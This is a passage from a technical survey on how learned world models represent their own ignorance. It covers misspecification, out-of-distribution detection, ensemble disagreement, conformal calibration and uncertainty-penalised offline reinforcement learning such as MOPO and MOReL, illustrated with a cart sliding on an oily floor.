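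A model that assumes one drag constant k for the whole floor cannot represent ignorance about the oil. Suppose that gusts have a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s and that all the data come from carts moving at 1 m/s on dry floor. With little prior information, the posterior standard deviation of k after n transitions is 0.1/√n, which is 0.01 after 100 transitions and 0.001 after 10,000. The estimate of 0.5 is still wrong by 0.4 on the oil, so the error grows from 40 to 400 posterior standard deviations.

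Data from both surfaces would not correct this model either. With equal amounts from each, the posterior narrows around k = 0.7, which is wrong everywhere. Jewson (2026) explains in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that, under standard conditions, the posterior concentrates on the model in the class closest to the true process in Kullback-Leibler divergence, and collecting more data generally does not help.

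One remedy that Jewson reviews is to raise the likelihood to a power w below 1, which gives the data less weight. In the cart example, w = 0.01 increases the posterior standard deviation after 10,000 transitions from 0.001 to 0.01. But the posterior is still centred on 0.7, 20 standard deviations from the true values. A more flexible model would be better, but Jewson points out that even very complex models can be misspecified. With data from both surfaces, the designer could at least notice that the errors are larger than the gusts, which wouldn't be possible with data from the dry floor alone.

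### Can a learner detect unfamiliar inputs?

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024, extended from a 2022 conference paper) proves that no method can detect unfamiliar inputs in general. The learner trains on labelled examples from a familiar distribution. At test time, some inputs come from a second distribution it has never seen, and it must flag these while classifying the rest. The task is *learnable* if the learner's error approaches the lowest possible error as the training set grows, whichever two distributions it faces.

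Out-of-distribution detection is not learnable when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data may overlap, and ruling out overlap is not always enough to make it learnable. Fang and colleagues show that, without overlap, detection is learnable for fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

Suppose no recorded run of the cart passed 6 m. A cart at 6.5 m might be a rare case of the usual behaviour or a sign of something new. The learner has the same record in both cases, so it must treat the cart the same way. A larger record might settle this case, but however large a record is, the distribution it was drawn from could be spread so thinly that the record misses most of the possible inputs.

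In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthen the negative result by proving that excluding overlap is not enough to make detection learnable, even if the learner can use any detection rule and draw as many samples as it needs. They also show that detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones. The learner can then accept inputs within τ of a recorded one and flag the rest. This rule never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the record grows.

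With τ = 1 m, this rule accepts cart positions up to 7 m and flags the oil. If the oil began at 6.5 m, the rule would accept half a metre of it, so the guarantee depends on a distance the designer must know in advance. A system with many variables also needs an enormous record before false alarms become rare, because of the curse of dimensionality.

Still, choosing τ takes less knowledge than predicting how a cart moves on oil, so a weaker form of the original argument holds. Recognising unfamiliar inputs can require weaker assumptions than prediction, but it does require some. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and common benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A planner cannot rely on that separation, because it can approach the edge of the data in small steps.

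### Why prediction loss does not teach a model its ignorance

Some methods train a network to output its own epistemic uncertainty directly. To predict a jammed wheel, such a network outputs a distribution Q over possible jam probabilities q. Training then compares values of q drawn from Q with the outcome y, which is 1 for a jam and 0 otherwise. With squared error, the average loss is

E(q − y)² = (q̄ − y)² + Var(q),

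where q̄ is the mean of Q. Any spread in Q increases the loss, so the best strategy is to have none. After 300 pushes without a jam, the network with the lowest loss is certain that the jam probability is zero. It would be just as certain after three.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, show that the losses proposed for this purpose do not reward faithful uncertainty. They trace the problem to the data, because a record of jams contains samples of y, from which a learner can estimate q, but can never contain samples of Q, since the true q is a constant. Epistemic uncertainty is a property of the learner, so the environment supplies no correct value of it to train on. *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) extends the analysis and concludes that there seems to be no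 meaningful loss of this kind that rewards faithful uncertainty.

A designer can avoid the collapse by penalising Q for moving away from a prior distribution over q. The spread of Q then depends on that prior and on the penalty's weight. Bengs and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian. Their result therefore rules out learning epistemic uncertainty without a prior, but leaves room for methods that state their prior assumptions.

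### Disputes over the two kinds of uncertainty

Other critics question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be separated at all. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which seems random until someone measures the coin's state precisely enough to predict how it will land. The boundary between them is therefore clear only relative to a model. For the cart, it shifts when the designer adds a position sensor.

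Bickford Smith and colleagues object that researchers use the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for more than two quantities. Some use "aleatoric" for the randomness of the data source, for example, while others use it for the uncertainty that a model would still have after unlimited data. The entropy formula only estimates how much unlimited data would reduce the model's uncertainty, and the estimate can be very inaccurate. Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend starting from the decision at hand and asking how much particular new data should reduce the expected loss.

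Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also overlap in experiments. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, cites findings that aleatoric estimates detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as epistemic ones do. It concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty cannot be separated exactly.

*Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical reason for some of this overlap. When a handful of models are all nearly certain of the same outcome, the aleatoric part of the total uncertainty has to be larger than the epistemic part. Suppose that four of five models rule out a jam and the fifth gives it a probability of 1 per cent. The total uncertainty is 0.021 bits, and the formula counts 0.016 of that as aleatoric, even though the models disagree about whether a jam is possible at all.

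Christensen and colleagues find that using more models reduces this effect. In their tests on image classifiers with 4 to 41 million parameters, the epistemic share of the uncertainty fell to about 20 per cent in the largest networks. Detection of unfamiliar classes improved as this share fell, so the measure can still be useful when the epistemic share is small.

There is also evidence that a model can separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports that its epistemic measure tracked prediction errors, and that its aleatoric measure tracked disagreement between human annotators when training included labels for it. The model was designed to keep the two apart, so the result does not show that the entropy formula separates them in other models.

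Such results are hard to compare because researchers test different things. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) found that standard tests rank the same methods differently. A measure that detects unfamiliar inputs well may not be good at estimating how much a particular error could be reduced. To provide a common standard, *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) released 13 partly synthetic data sets with known posteriors. Researchers can use them to check an estimate against the exact value, but that value is exact only under the assumptions used to generate the data.

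### The cost of a false alarm

A rough measure of ignorance can still be useful, because a false alarm often does much less harm than a confident error. Suppose the track ends at 15 m, and the penalty is 100 for losing the cart and 1 for stopping unnecessarily at 6 m. Stopping is the better choice whenever the probability of losing the cart is above 1 per cent. Two learners with different priors might put this probability at 5 and 40 per cent, but both should stop the cart. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) describes the KWIK framework as the extreme case, in which the penalty is infinite for a mistake and finite for an "I don't know".

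This reply fails for the model with one drag constant, which would assign almost no chance of running off the track to a cart that enters the oil at 1 m/s. False alarms can also become expensive. If each stop costs 1% of the cart's price and a detector stops the cart 1,000 times for every loss it prevents, the stops cost ten times as much as the cart.

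## How reliable are measures of ignorance in learned world models?

Whether stopping an agent is worthwhile depends on how well a measure of ignorance separates wrong predictions from right ones. Current measures do this fairly well for single steps and short clips close to the training data. They are less reliable after the policy changes and in long rollouts, where a planner depends on them most.

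### Ensembles, latent predictors and sampling seeds

The standard method trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. In a *probabilistic ensemble*, network i outputs a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for the next state. The average of the variances σᵢ² is an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means μᵢ, called *ensemble disagreement*, is an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If five networks predict next speeds of 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 m/s for the cart, the standard deviation of their means is 0.014 m/s. If they predict 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 m/s, the standard deviation is 0.2 m/s. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) uses the variance across five networks in this way during long rollouts of a robot model.

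Zidan and colleagues describe high disagreement between networks as a signal that the model is extrapolating. Networks that fit the same data can make different predictions outside it, but they don't have to. By Xu and colleagues' theorem, five idealised ReLU networks with enough varied data from the dry floor would all predict 0.5 m/s for a cart crossing the oil at 1 m/s. Their disagreement would be close to zero even though their error would be 0.4 m/s.

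Separately trained latent models give their codes different meanings, so designers usually train one world model and then several small networks that each predict its next code from the current code and the action. The spread between these predictions is the *latent disagreement*. It measures ignorance only about the step from one code to the next. If the encoder represents the scene wrongly, all the networks start from the same wrong code, and their predictions may agree perfectly.

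Generative models allow a measure that takes less computation. They turn random noise into a prediction, so a designer can run the same model with several random seeds and measure how much the predictions vary. *Intercepting the Future* (2026), a paper on robots that handle moving objects, stops a rollout when this variance exceeds the 90th percentile of its training values, or after 10 steps. But all the samples come from one set of weights, so their spread reflects the randomness that the model predicts. The variance should therefore be high for a good model of a die, even if nothing is missing from that model, and may be zero for a model that is confidently wrong.

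### Conformal calibration

None of these scores has a natural scale. A disagreement of 0.2 might accompany an error of 0.01 in one model and an error of 1 in another. *Conformal calibration* turns a score into a threshold with a stated error rate. The designer sets aside n transitions not used in training and scores each one, for example by the distance between the predicted and the actual next state. For an error rate α, the threshold q is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The model then outputs the set of all states within a distance q of its prediction, instead of a single next state.

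With 99 calibration transitions and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If these transitions and a new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order in which the 100 could have occurred is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90 per cent probability of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the actual next state. This argument assumes nothing about the quality of the model, but a poor model gets a large q and sets too wide to be useful.

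The guarantee applies to average coverage over all transitions. If one transition in ten involves contact with an object, the prediction sets could miss the true outcome of every contact and still reach 90 per cent coverage.

Designers can calibrate a warning signal in the same way, and some already do for robot safety filters. Setting the alarm threshold at the 90th percentile of the signal under familiar conditions limits false alarms to about 10 per cent of familiar steps, but not the number of wrong predictions that pass without an alarm, because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar steps.

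### What a change of policy does to the guarantee

Exchangeability fails as soon as a planner chooses different actions. Suppose 90 per cent of the cart's calibration transitions are slow, with errors below 0.05 m/s, and 10 per cent are fast, with errors between 0.2 and 0.4 m/s. The threshold for 90 per cent coverage is then about 0.05 m/s. If a new policy drives fast half the time, the prediction sets contain the true next speed only about 50 per cent of the time, even though the model and the floor are unchanged.

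The remedy is to weight each calibration transition by how much more often its state and action occur under the new policy:

w(s, a) = (share of s, a under the new policy) / (share of s, a in the calibration data).

In the example, slow transitions get a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and fast ones get 0.5/0.1, or 5. The threshold must now cover 90 per cent of the total weight, so it rises until it includes four fifths of the fast transitions.

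Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, tested this with a released world model and 192 recorded one-step transitions of a real robot arm. The model's errors were larger for larger movements (correlation 0.80). Mittal and Gupta drew calibration data that favoured small movements and test data that favoured large ones, and increased this difference in steps. The target was 90 per cent coverage.

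| Total-variation distance between calibration and test data | Coverage without weights (%) | Coverage with estimated weights (%) | Effective number of calibration transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2 | 90.3 | 500 |
| 0.25 | 81.6 | 90.6 | 366 |
| 0.46 | 69.0 | 91.8 | 175 |
| 0.64 | 55.0 | 90.9 | 73 |

The last column gives the number of equally weighted transitions that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. This number shrinks because a few transitions with large weights dominate the calculation. Capping the weights at 5 raised it from 73 to 125 under the strongest shift, but coverage fell to 83.8 per cent.

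To estimate the weights, Mittal and Gupta trained a classifier to distinguish calibration inputs from test inputs, which doesn't require knowing the outcomes. They prove that coverage can fall below its target by at most the total-variation distance between the true test distribution and the one the estimated weights imply. That distance stayed below 1 percentage point.

This was a favourable case because the classifier received exactly the quantity that defined the shift, and every test transition came from the same set of 192 as the calibration data. As with the coverage ratio, the method offers no guarantee when a policy leaves the support of the data. It also assumes that the same state and action still lead to the same outcomes. If someone spills oil at the 3-metre mark, no weighting of the old transitions gives the right threshold.

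The guarantee also covers only one step. If each of 50 steps had an independent 90 per cent chance of staying within its set, the whole rollout would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of doing so. Requiring 99.8 per cent at each step would raise that to at least 90 per cent, provided the guarantee held at every step. It need not hold after the first, because the inputs are then the model's own predictions, which are not exchangeable with the true states used for calibration.

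### Warning signals in a model of 210 tasks

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, looked for warning signals inside a generative world model. They call a prediction a hallucination if it looks convincing but does not match the environment, and they argue that hallucinations result mainly from poor coverage in the training data.

MMBench2 was built to control what the model had seen. The data set contains 65,600 runs and 427 hours of video from 210 simulated tasks, ranging from robot manipulation to arcade games. The behaviour comes from expert policies, disturbed versions of those policies, random actions and human players. The model has 350 million parameters and was trained on 200 of the tasks, while the other 10 were held back. It follows the design of Dreamer 4, in which a tokenizer compresses each frame into a code, a transformer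 produces the next code from noise in several small steps, and a decoder draws the frame.

Hansen and Wang distinguish three failures:

- In a *perceptual* failure, the tokenizer already misrepresents the current frame. An unfamiliar maze may come back with the walls of a maze from training.
- In an *action-ignoring* failure, the prediction hardly changes when the action does.
- In a *scene-diverging* failure, the rollout shows impossible events, such as a ball that returns to play by itself after a point in Pong.

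Hansen and Wang propose three warning signals that need no labels or extra training. The *round-trip residual*, ‖ẑ − Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖, is the difference between the predicted code ẑ and the code obtained by decoding ẑ into an image and encoding that image again. *Flow instability* is how much the model's estimate of the finished code changes during the later denoising steps. *Seed variance* is the spread of the next code across random seeds. All three also rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide each by the typical change of the code per step.

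Each warning signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with rollout quality on 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from the training tasks, so rollouts with stronger warnings were usually worse. Quality was measured as the gain in decibels over a prediction that repeats the last frame.

Part of this correlation may come from scene motion rather than ignorance. In a nearly still scene, repeating the last frame is almost perfect, so even a good model improves on it only slightly. The warning signal is also divided by the amount of motion, which makes it large when there is little motion. Hansen and Wang report how well each signal identifies failures as an AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance. For diverging scenes, the signals scored between 0.919 and 0.939, but scene motion alone scored 0.927. The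 signals' advantage over motion was clearer for ignored actions, where they scored between 0.868 and 0.887 and motion scored 0.803.

The evidence that coverage causes the failures is also mixed. Distance to the nearest training examples measures coverage more directly, but it scored only 0.814 for ignored actions and 0.731 for diverging scenes. The transformer's additional training provides better evidence. Rollouts improved by about 0.46 decibels more when that training sampled all tasks equally often than when it used ordinary sampling, which favours tasks with long recordings.

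Image reconstruction quality fell from about 38 decibels on ten familiar tasks to 17 on the ten unseen ones, roughly a 120-fold increase in squared error. The average round-trip residual rose from 1.3 to 3.9, so this signal did respond to the unfamiliar scenes. The poor reconstruction came largely from the tokenizer's narrow training, since a publicly available tokenizer trained on far more varied video reconstructed the same scenes at 36.6 decibels.

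Hansen and Wang then used the round-trip residual to decide what data to collect. The model simulated several candidate runs, and the agent carried out the one with the largest predicted residual. They fine-tuned the model on 50 runs per task, collected either this way or from other sources, and measured planning performance on a scale from 0 to 1, on which a random policy scored 0.118.

| Data for fine-tuning | Reconstruction on unseen tasks (dB) | Planning score on unseen tasks |
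|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2 | 0.276 |
| No actions (agent stays passive) | 34.7 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 35.8 | 0.228 |
| Runs chosen by the warning signal | 36.1 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 35.9 | 0.362 |
| Human players | 37.1 | 0.362 |
| All sources together | 37.9 | 0.390 |

The warning signal thus closed more than half of the gap between no new data and expert data, without an expert. The table also shows that image quality is a poor predictor of planning performance. Fine-tuning on passive runs doubled the reconstruction score in decibels but made planning worse than no fine-tuning, possibly because the planner starts its search from the suggestions of a network that imitates recorded behaviour, and passive runs are bad behaviour to imitate. This reliance on imitation may also have favoured the expert data.

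Each planning score averages only three episodes per task, so small differences mean little. On the ten familiar tasks, data chosen using the signal gave a score of 0.332, barely better than the 0.316 for passive runs. Hansen and Wang also note that they tested only simulated tasks and one model size, so the results may not hold for much larger models or real robots.

### Disagreement that falls while the error grows

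Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, report a less encouraging result for latent disagreement. They trained five models with Dreamer's recurrent state-space design on each of four simulated control tasks, which involved moving a pole, a hopper, a walker and a cheetah-like body. For each model, they also trained five networks to predict the next code, and they measured disagreement by how far apart the five predicted distributions were.

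From each model's own runs, Berger and colleagues selected ten starting states with very low disagreement, which they treated as familiar, and ten with very high disagreement, which they treated as unfamiliar. The model then predicted 50 steps from each starting state, with the trained policy choosing actions based on the predicted states. The researchers replayed the same actions in the simulator and compared the predicted body positions with the true ones.

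The position error grew along the rollouts from both kinds of starting state. Disagreement, however, stayed low throughout the rollouts from familiar states, and in those from unfamiliar states it started high but soon fell to the same level. Berger and colleagues explain this by an *attractor*, meaning that the imagined codes drift towards regions that were common in training, where the five networks agree.

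Suppose a latent model trained on the dry floor starts from a cart on the oil at 9 m, moving at 1 m/s. Its next code might be the one that normally represents a cart at 5 m moving at 0.5 m/s. All five predictors handle that code perfectly and agree that the cart will stop at 6 m, but the real cart will roll on to 19 m. The predictors agree because the next step from that code is familiar. Disagreement measures only this familiarity, so it cannot detect that the code no longer describes the real cart.

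Regression to the mean could account for some of the fall in disagreement, because Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar states for their high disagreement. It would not explain why disagreement stayed low from familiar states while the error grew. The extra network that converts codes into body positions is also unlikely to be the cause, because it gave accurate positions when the model started from familiar states and received a fresh image at every step.

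The predicted rewards were also systematically too high in rollouts without fresh images, probably because well-trained agents spend much of their time in rewarding states, so familiar codes tend to be rewarding ones. Drift towards familiar codes can therefore mislead a planner by making a plan look both more rewarding and better supported by the data than it is.

For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined a probabilistic ensemble that predicts the physical state of a similar cheetah-like body. The ensemble's rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, and its members disagreed more as the error grew. This comparison uses selected example rollouts in one environment, and Berger and colleagues describe the evidence for the attractor itself as qualitative.

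*The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, a driving study by Kwon, Delavari and Nam, supports the same conclusion. They trained a small classifier to detect obstacles from the codes of a recurrent state-space model. Its AUROC was 0.85 on codes informed by current images, but on imagined codes it fell steadily to 0.71 over 15 steps. Without direct access to the obstacles' coordinates, the planner avoided none of them.

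Kwon and colleagues attribute the decline to the transition model, since the classifier stayed the same. But the classifier may also work less well on imagined codes, which differ from those it was trained on. Ensemble disagreement identified obstacles with an AUROC of only 0.52, close to chance. This is limited evidence of failure, because the members of an ensemble can be expected to agree about a familiar obstacle. A more direct test would check whether disagreement rises when the obstacle vanishes from the imagined scene. The study also used only one training run.

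### Do the two results conflict?

Hansen and Wang find warning signals that track rollout quality, while Berger and colleagues find one that stops tracking it. Their experiments differ in almost every important respect.

| | Hansen and Wang | Berger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Sequences of 24 frames | Rollouts of 50 steps |
| Architecture | Transformer that generates codes from noise | Recurrent state-space model |
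| Signal | Round-trip residual, flow instability, seed variance | Disagreement between five latent predictors |
| Error | Image quality relative to a still frame | Distance between predicted and true body positions |
| Actions | From recorded runs | Chosen by the policy inside the model |
| Comparison | Between sequences from 200 tasks | Between steps of a rollout |

The last row alone could reconcile the findings, because a signal can be lower for easy tasks than for hard ones and still fall during every rollout. The correlation of −0.80 pools sequences from 200 very different tasks, so differences between tasks could produce much of it. A planner choosing between two plans for the same task needs a signal that is reliable within that task.

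The choice of actions probably matters too. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate experiment in which models generated 40-step rollouts with random actions. These rollouts drifted away from familiar states, not back towards them. A trained policy mostly picks familiar actions, which may strengthen the drift towards familiar codes.

The error measures could also give conflicting results for the same rollout. An imagined walker that is half a stride out of step has badly wrong body positions but mostly correct pixels, while an error in the background pattern worsens the image score even when the body positions are correct.

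The results are therefore compatible, but those of Hansen and Wang do not show that their signals would escape the attractor. The round-trip residual is low whenever the tokenizer can represent the decoded image well, so it would also be low for a clean image of the wrong maze. Hansen and Wang call this kind of failure perceptual, and it resembles the drift that Berger and colleagues describe. The residual did rise on the unseen tasks, which suggests that the substitution was usually far from clean. Testing the signals on longer rollouts against true physical states would settle the question.

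### Attempted repairs

The *Lucid World Model* of Wen and colleagues learns how much experience supports each prediction. DreamerV3 describes the next state with a set of categorical variables and mixes 1 per cent of pure chance into each predicted distribution. In the new model this share varies. The output layer produces an amount of evidence for each possible value, and if S is the total, the *doubt* about the transition is

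u = W / (W + S),

where W is the weight of the prior, usually 2. In a simple table, S would be the number of times that the state-action pair occurred. A pair with 8 recorded transitions has a doubt of 0.2. A pair that never occurred has a doubt of 1, even if its state and its action are both familiar separately. On this scale, the fixed 1 per cent in DreamerV3 corresponds to 198 observations of every pair, including pairs absent from the data.

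A network has no such counter, and its prediction loss does not determine the amount of evidence, S, because many values of S lead to the same prediction. Wen and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls the evidence towards zero, so that only observed transitions keep it high. The measure depends on a prior, as Bengs and colleagues would expect. Wen and colleagues prove that the measured doubt tracks experience when each pair has separate evidence. In a network, where all pairs share the same weights, only experiments can show whether it does.

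Doubt at each step reduces the *trust* in everything that follows. The trust in a step is 1 − u, rescaled to equal 1 at the minimum doubt of 0.01, and the trust in a rollout is the product of the trust in its steps. With a doubt of 0.1 at each of ten steps, about 39 per cent of the trust remains. Because the product can never rise, a rollout that passes through unfamiliar codes remains suspect after it returns to familiar ones. This addresses the problem that disagreement falls during rollouts from unfamiliar starting states. It would not help with rollouts from familiar starting states if doubt, like disagreement, stayed low while the error grew.

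Wen and colleagues added their method to four existing world models and compared it with seventeen other measures. In one test, they opened a sealed door in a maze after training and checked whether each measure was higher in the new room than in familiar ones. The table gives the AUROC.

| World model | Doubt | Entropy of the prediction | Latent ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
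| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Values below 0.5 mean that a measure rated the new room as more familiar than the old ones. The new room had the same walls as the rest of the maze, so the models made sharp predictions there.

In another test, random actions replaced the policy's actions during imagined rollouts. With DreamerV3, average doubt rose by between 30 and 133 per cent on four tasks, while latent disagreement changed by less than 10 per cent. Unlike the AUROC, these percentages do not fairly compare how well the measures detect a problem, because a measure that always moves from 100 to 101 would detect every corrupted rollout despite rising by only 1 per cent.

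Doubt also triggered an alarm before each of 20 consecutive real falls, while prediction entropy did so before none of them. In a single pair of runs through a maze with a repainted dead end, an agent that turned back when its doubt stayed high reached the goal in 190 steps, compared with 362 without this rule. The pattern of alarms is more convincing, since 143 of 145 occurred inside rooms that had changed.

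For planning, it matters more whether doubt is highest where the rollout is wrong. In one task, Wen and colleagues dropped the fifth of imagined steps with the lowest trust, and the average error of the remaining steps fell by 32 per cent, compared with 19 per cent when they dropped the steps with the highest single-step doubt. But dropping the latest steps worked about as well as using trust, because later predictions are usually worse. When they compared only steps at the same depth, trust still reduced the error by up to 23 per cent, so it helps predict error to some extent beyond the effect of rollout length.

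However, a model's estimated uncertainty is not calibrated to the size of its error. During one model's training, one-step error fell nearly 25-fold while estimated uncertainty only halved.

*Learning to Be Uncertain* (Wan, Gan and Zhan, 2026) accounts for rollout length during training. Its ensemble learns from videos without recorded actions by predicting frames at random distances into the future, and an additional loss encourages the predicted variance to grow with that distance. After fine-tuning, the model outperformed earlier methods on three collections of control tasks.

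Higher task scores do not establish that the variance is accurate. The loss is designed to make the variance grow with the horizon, so this growth is not evidence that the model has detected its errors. Some errors level off, as the cart's speed error on dry floor does after a few steps, and a variance that kept rising would overstate them. A variance that depended only on the horizon would also be the same for familiar and unfamiliar starting states. An agent could use it to trust step 40 less than step 4, but not to choose between two 40-step plans.

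### Misstated randomness

A model can also be wrong about pure chance, where the uncertainty doesn't come from missing knowledge about a particular situation. *CaliBench* (Sadeghi, Seidenschwarz and colleagues, 2026) tested six video models on nine scenes with known odds, including a die, a roulette wheel, a card draw and a ball that falls through rows of pegs. Each model received the same first image and prompt 32 times with different random seeds. A vision-language model read the outcome from each video and agreed with human readers in 94 per cent of a sample.

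Of the 54 combinations of model and scene, 44 produced enough readable videos to test. In 28 of these, the outcomes differed from the true odds by more than chance could plausibly explain, even after correcting for the number of tests. The models usually erred by producing a few outcomes far too often. For example, a ball that falls through ten rows of pegs should land in the central bin about 25 per cent of the time, but in most models it landed there much more often.

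Sadeghi and colleagues measured each error by total-variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move between outcomes to match the correct distribution. Even a fair die would average about 0.16 over 32 throws. The best model on the die scored 0.28. Veo 3.1 scored worst, at 0.83, because it produced the same face every time.

The remaining 16 combinations can't be assumed to be calibrated, since 32 videos are only enough to reveal large errors. The models generated video from an image and a prompt, without an agent's actions. No model was best or worst throughout. Some of the concentration in outcomes comes from guidance, a setting that makes a video follow its prompt more closely. In the one model where users could change this setting, weaker guidance spread the outcomes more widely but produced fewer videos with a readable result.

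These errors make variation between seeds an unreliable measure of ignorance. An alarm based on seed variance would classify Veo 3.1's prediction for the die as certain, although a real die would show a different face in five out of six throws.

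## How should an agent act on what its model does not know?

An agent that can estimate its model's ignorance still has to decide what to do about it. It can avoid actions whose outcomes the model predicts poorly, try them to learn more, or leave the decision to someone else. Researchers have built or analysed agents of all three kinds. One design subtracts estimated uncertainty from the reward to discourage such actions, while another adds it to encourage them.

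### Subtracting uncertainty from the reward

In *offline reinforcement learning*, an agent learns a policy from a fixed record and cannot collect more data. For this setting, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, proposed training the policy inside the learned model with a penalised reward,

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates the model's error for a state-action pair and λ sets the price of uncertainty.

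If u is never too small, the penalised value is a lower bound on the true one. The proof extends the comparison behind the simulation lemma from one step to a whole rollout. Let V be a policy's value in the true environment, and let

g(s, a) = Σ [P̂(s′) − P(s′)] V(s′)

be the amount by which the model overstates the average value of the next state. Replacing the model's transitions by the true ones, one step at a time, gives

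V(s₀) = E Σ γᵗ [r(s, a) − γg(s, a)],

where the average E is over rollouts in the model and the sum is over their steps t. Nobody can calculate g without knowing V. But if the rewards lie between 0 and R, then γg is at most γR/(2(1 − γ)) times the L1 error of the predicted transition. With λ = γR/(2(1 − γ)) and a u that is at least as large as the L1 error everywhere, λu is at least γg at every step. Subtracting λu therefore removes at least as much as the model can have added by mistake.

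The bound also limits how much the agent loses by trusting the penalised model. Let ε(π) be the total discounted uncertainty that a policy π meets in its rollouts. Its value in the unpenalised model is at least its true value minus λε(π), and the penalty subtracts another λε(π). The chosen policy has the highest penalised value, so its true value is at least

V(π) − 2λε(π) for every policy π.

ε should be small for the behaviour policy because the model was trained on that policy's data. The new policy should then do at least about as well as the behaviour policy, and may do much better if a good policy stays in regions that the model predicts well.

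These guarantees require a valid u, which practical versions do not have. Yu and colleagues used the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts for the next state, and they acknowledge that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee. It mainly measures predicted noise, so the penalty on the oil would be close to zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that such methods usually take u from ensemble disagreement. Ensemble disagreement can also be close to zero on the oil.

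The theoretical λ is also too large for most uses. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1 it is 49.5, so an L1 error of 0.02 cancels almost all of the reward for a perfect step. Yu and colleagues therefore leave λ for the user to choose. This is awkward in offline learning, because the obvious way to choose λ is to try several policies in the real environment.

### A penalty on the cart

Suppose the cart has ten seconds and two plans. The near plan stops at a mark inside the recorded 6 m and earns 5 in total. The far plan spends its last six seconds beyond 6 m. According to the dry-floor model, the cart stands at a mark at 10 m for the last four seconds and earns 2 per second, or 8 in total. In reality, it slides past the mark on the oil and earns nothing. Let u be 1 for every second beyond 6 m and 0 elsewhere, with no discounting because the plans are so short. The last column shows what would happen if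 the far mark were at 7 m, on dry floor, with the same timing.

| λ | Penalised value of the far plan | Choice | Actual reward, mark at 10 m | Actual reward, mark at 7 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Far | 0 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 5.6 | Far | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | Near | 5 | 5 |
| 1.4 | −0.4 | Near | 5 | 5 |

At λ = 1 the agent makes the right choice on the oily track, although the penalised value of 2 is still above the true value of 0. A valid lower bound would need a λ of at least 1.33. So a penalty can work without satisfying the theorem, as long as it ranks the plans correctly. On the dry floor the same penalty makes the agent score 3 points less, and the designer can't tell from the record which of the last two columns applies.

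### Halting at the edge of the known

*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) instead draws a hard boundary between known and unknown state-action pairs. A detector labels a pair as known if it can guarantee that the model's total-variation error there is at most α, and as unknown otherwise. In the modified model, every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and which gives a large negative reward at every step. If that reward is −2 per second, the far plan scores −10, because the first unknown step earns 0 and the cart then spends five seconds in HALT.

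The detector can label a state-action pair unknown even if the model predicts it perfectly. It labels a pair known only when the data are enough to guarantee the model's accuracy there, and the dry-floor record provides no such guarantee for the cart at 7 m. Kidambi and colleagues point out that a representation based on physics may support guarantees further from the data.

Their theorem says that a policy's value in the modified model exceeds its true value by no more than an error term that depends on α and on the estimated starting states. The cost of caution depends on T, the time at which the best policy first takes an unknown action. Apart from errors in the known region and in planning, the agent loses at most

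2R/(1 − γ) · E[γ^T],

where rewards lie between −R and R. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, values range from −100 to 100. If the best policy enters unknown territory after 100 steps, the loss can reach 73 points, but after 500 steps it is at most 1.3. More data of the same kind does not reduce this term if the behaviour policy never visits the unknown region. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that no offline method can do much better in the worst case.

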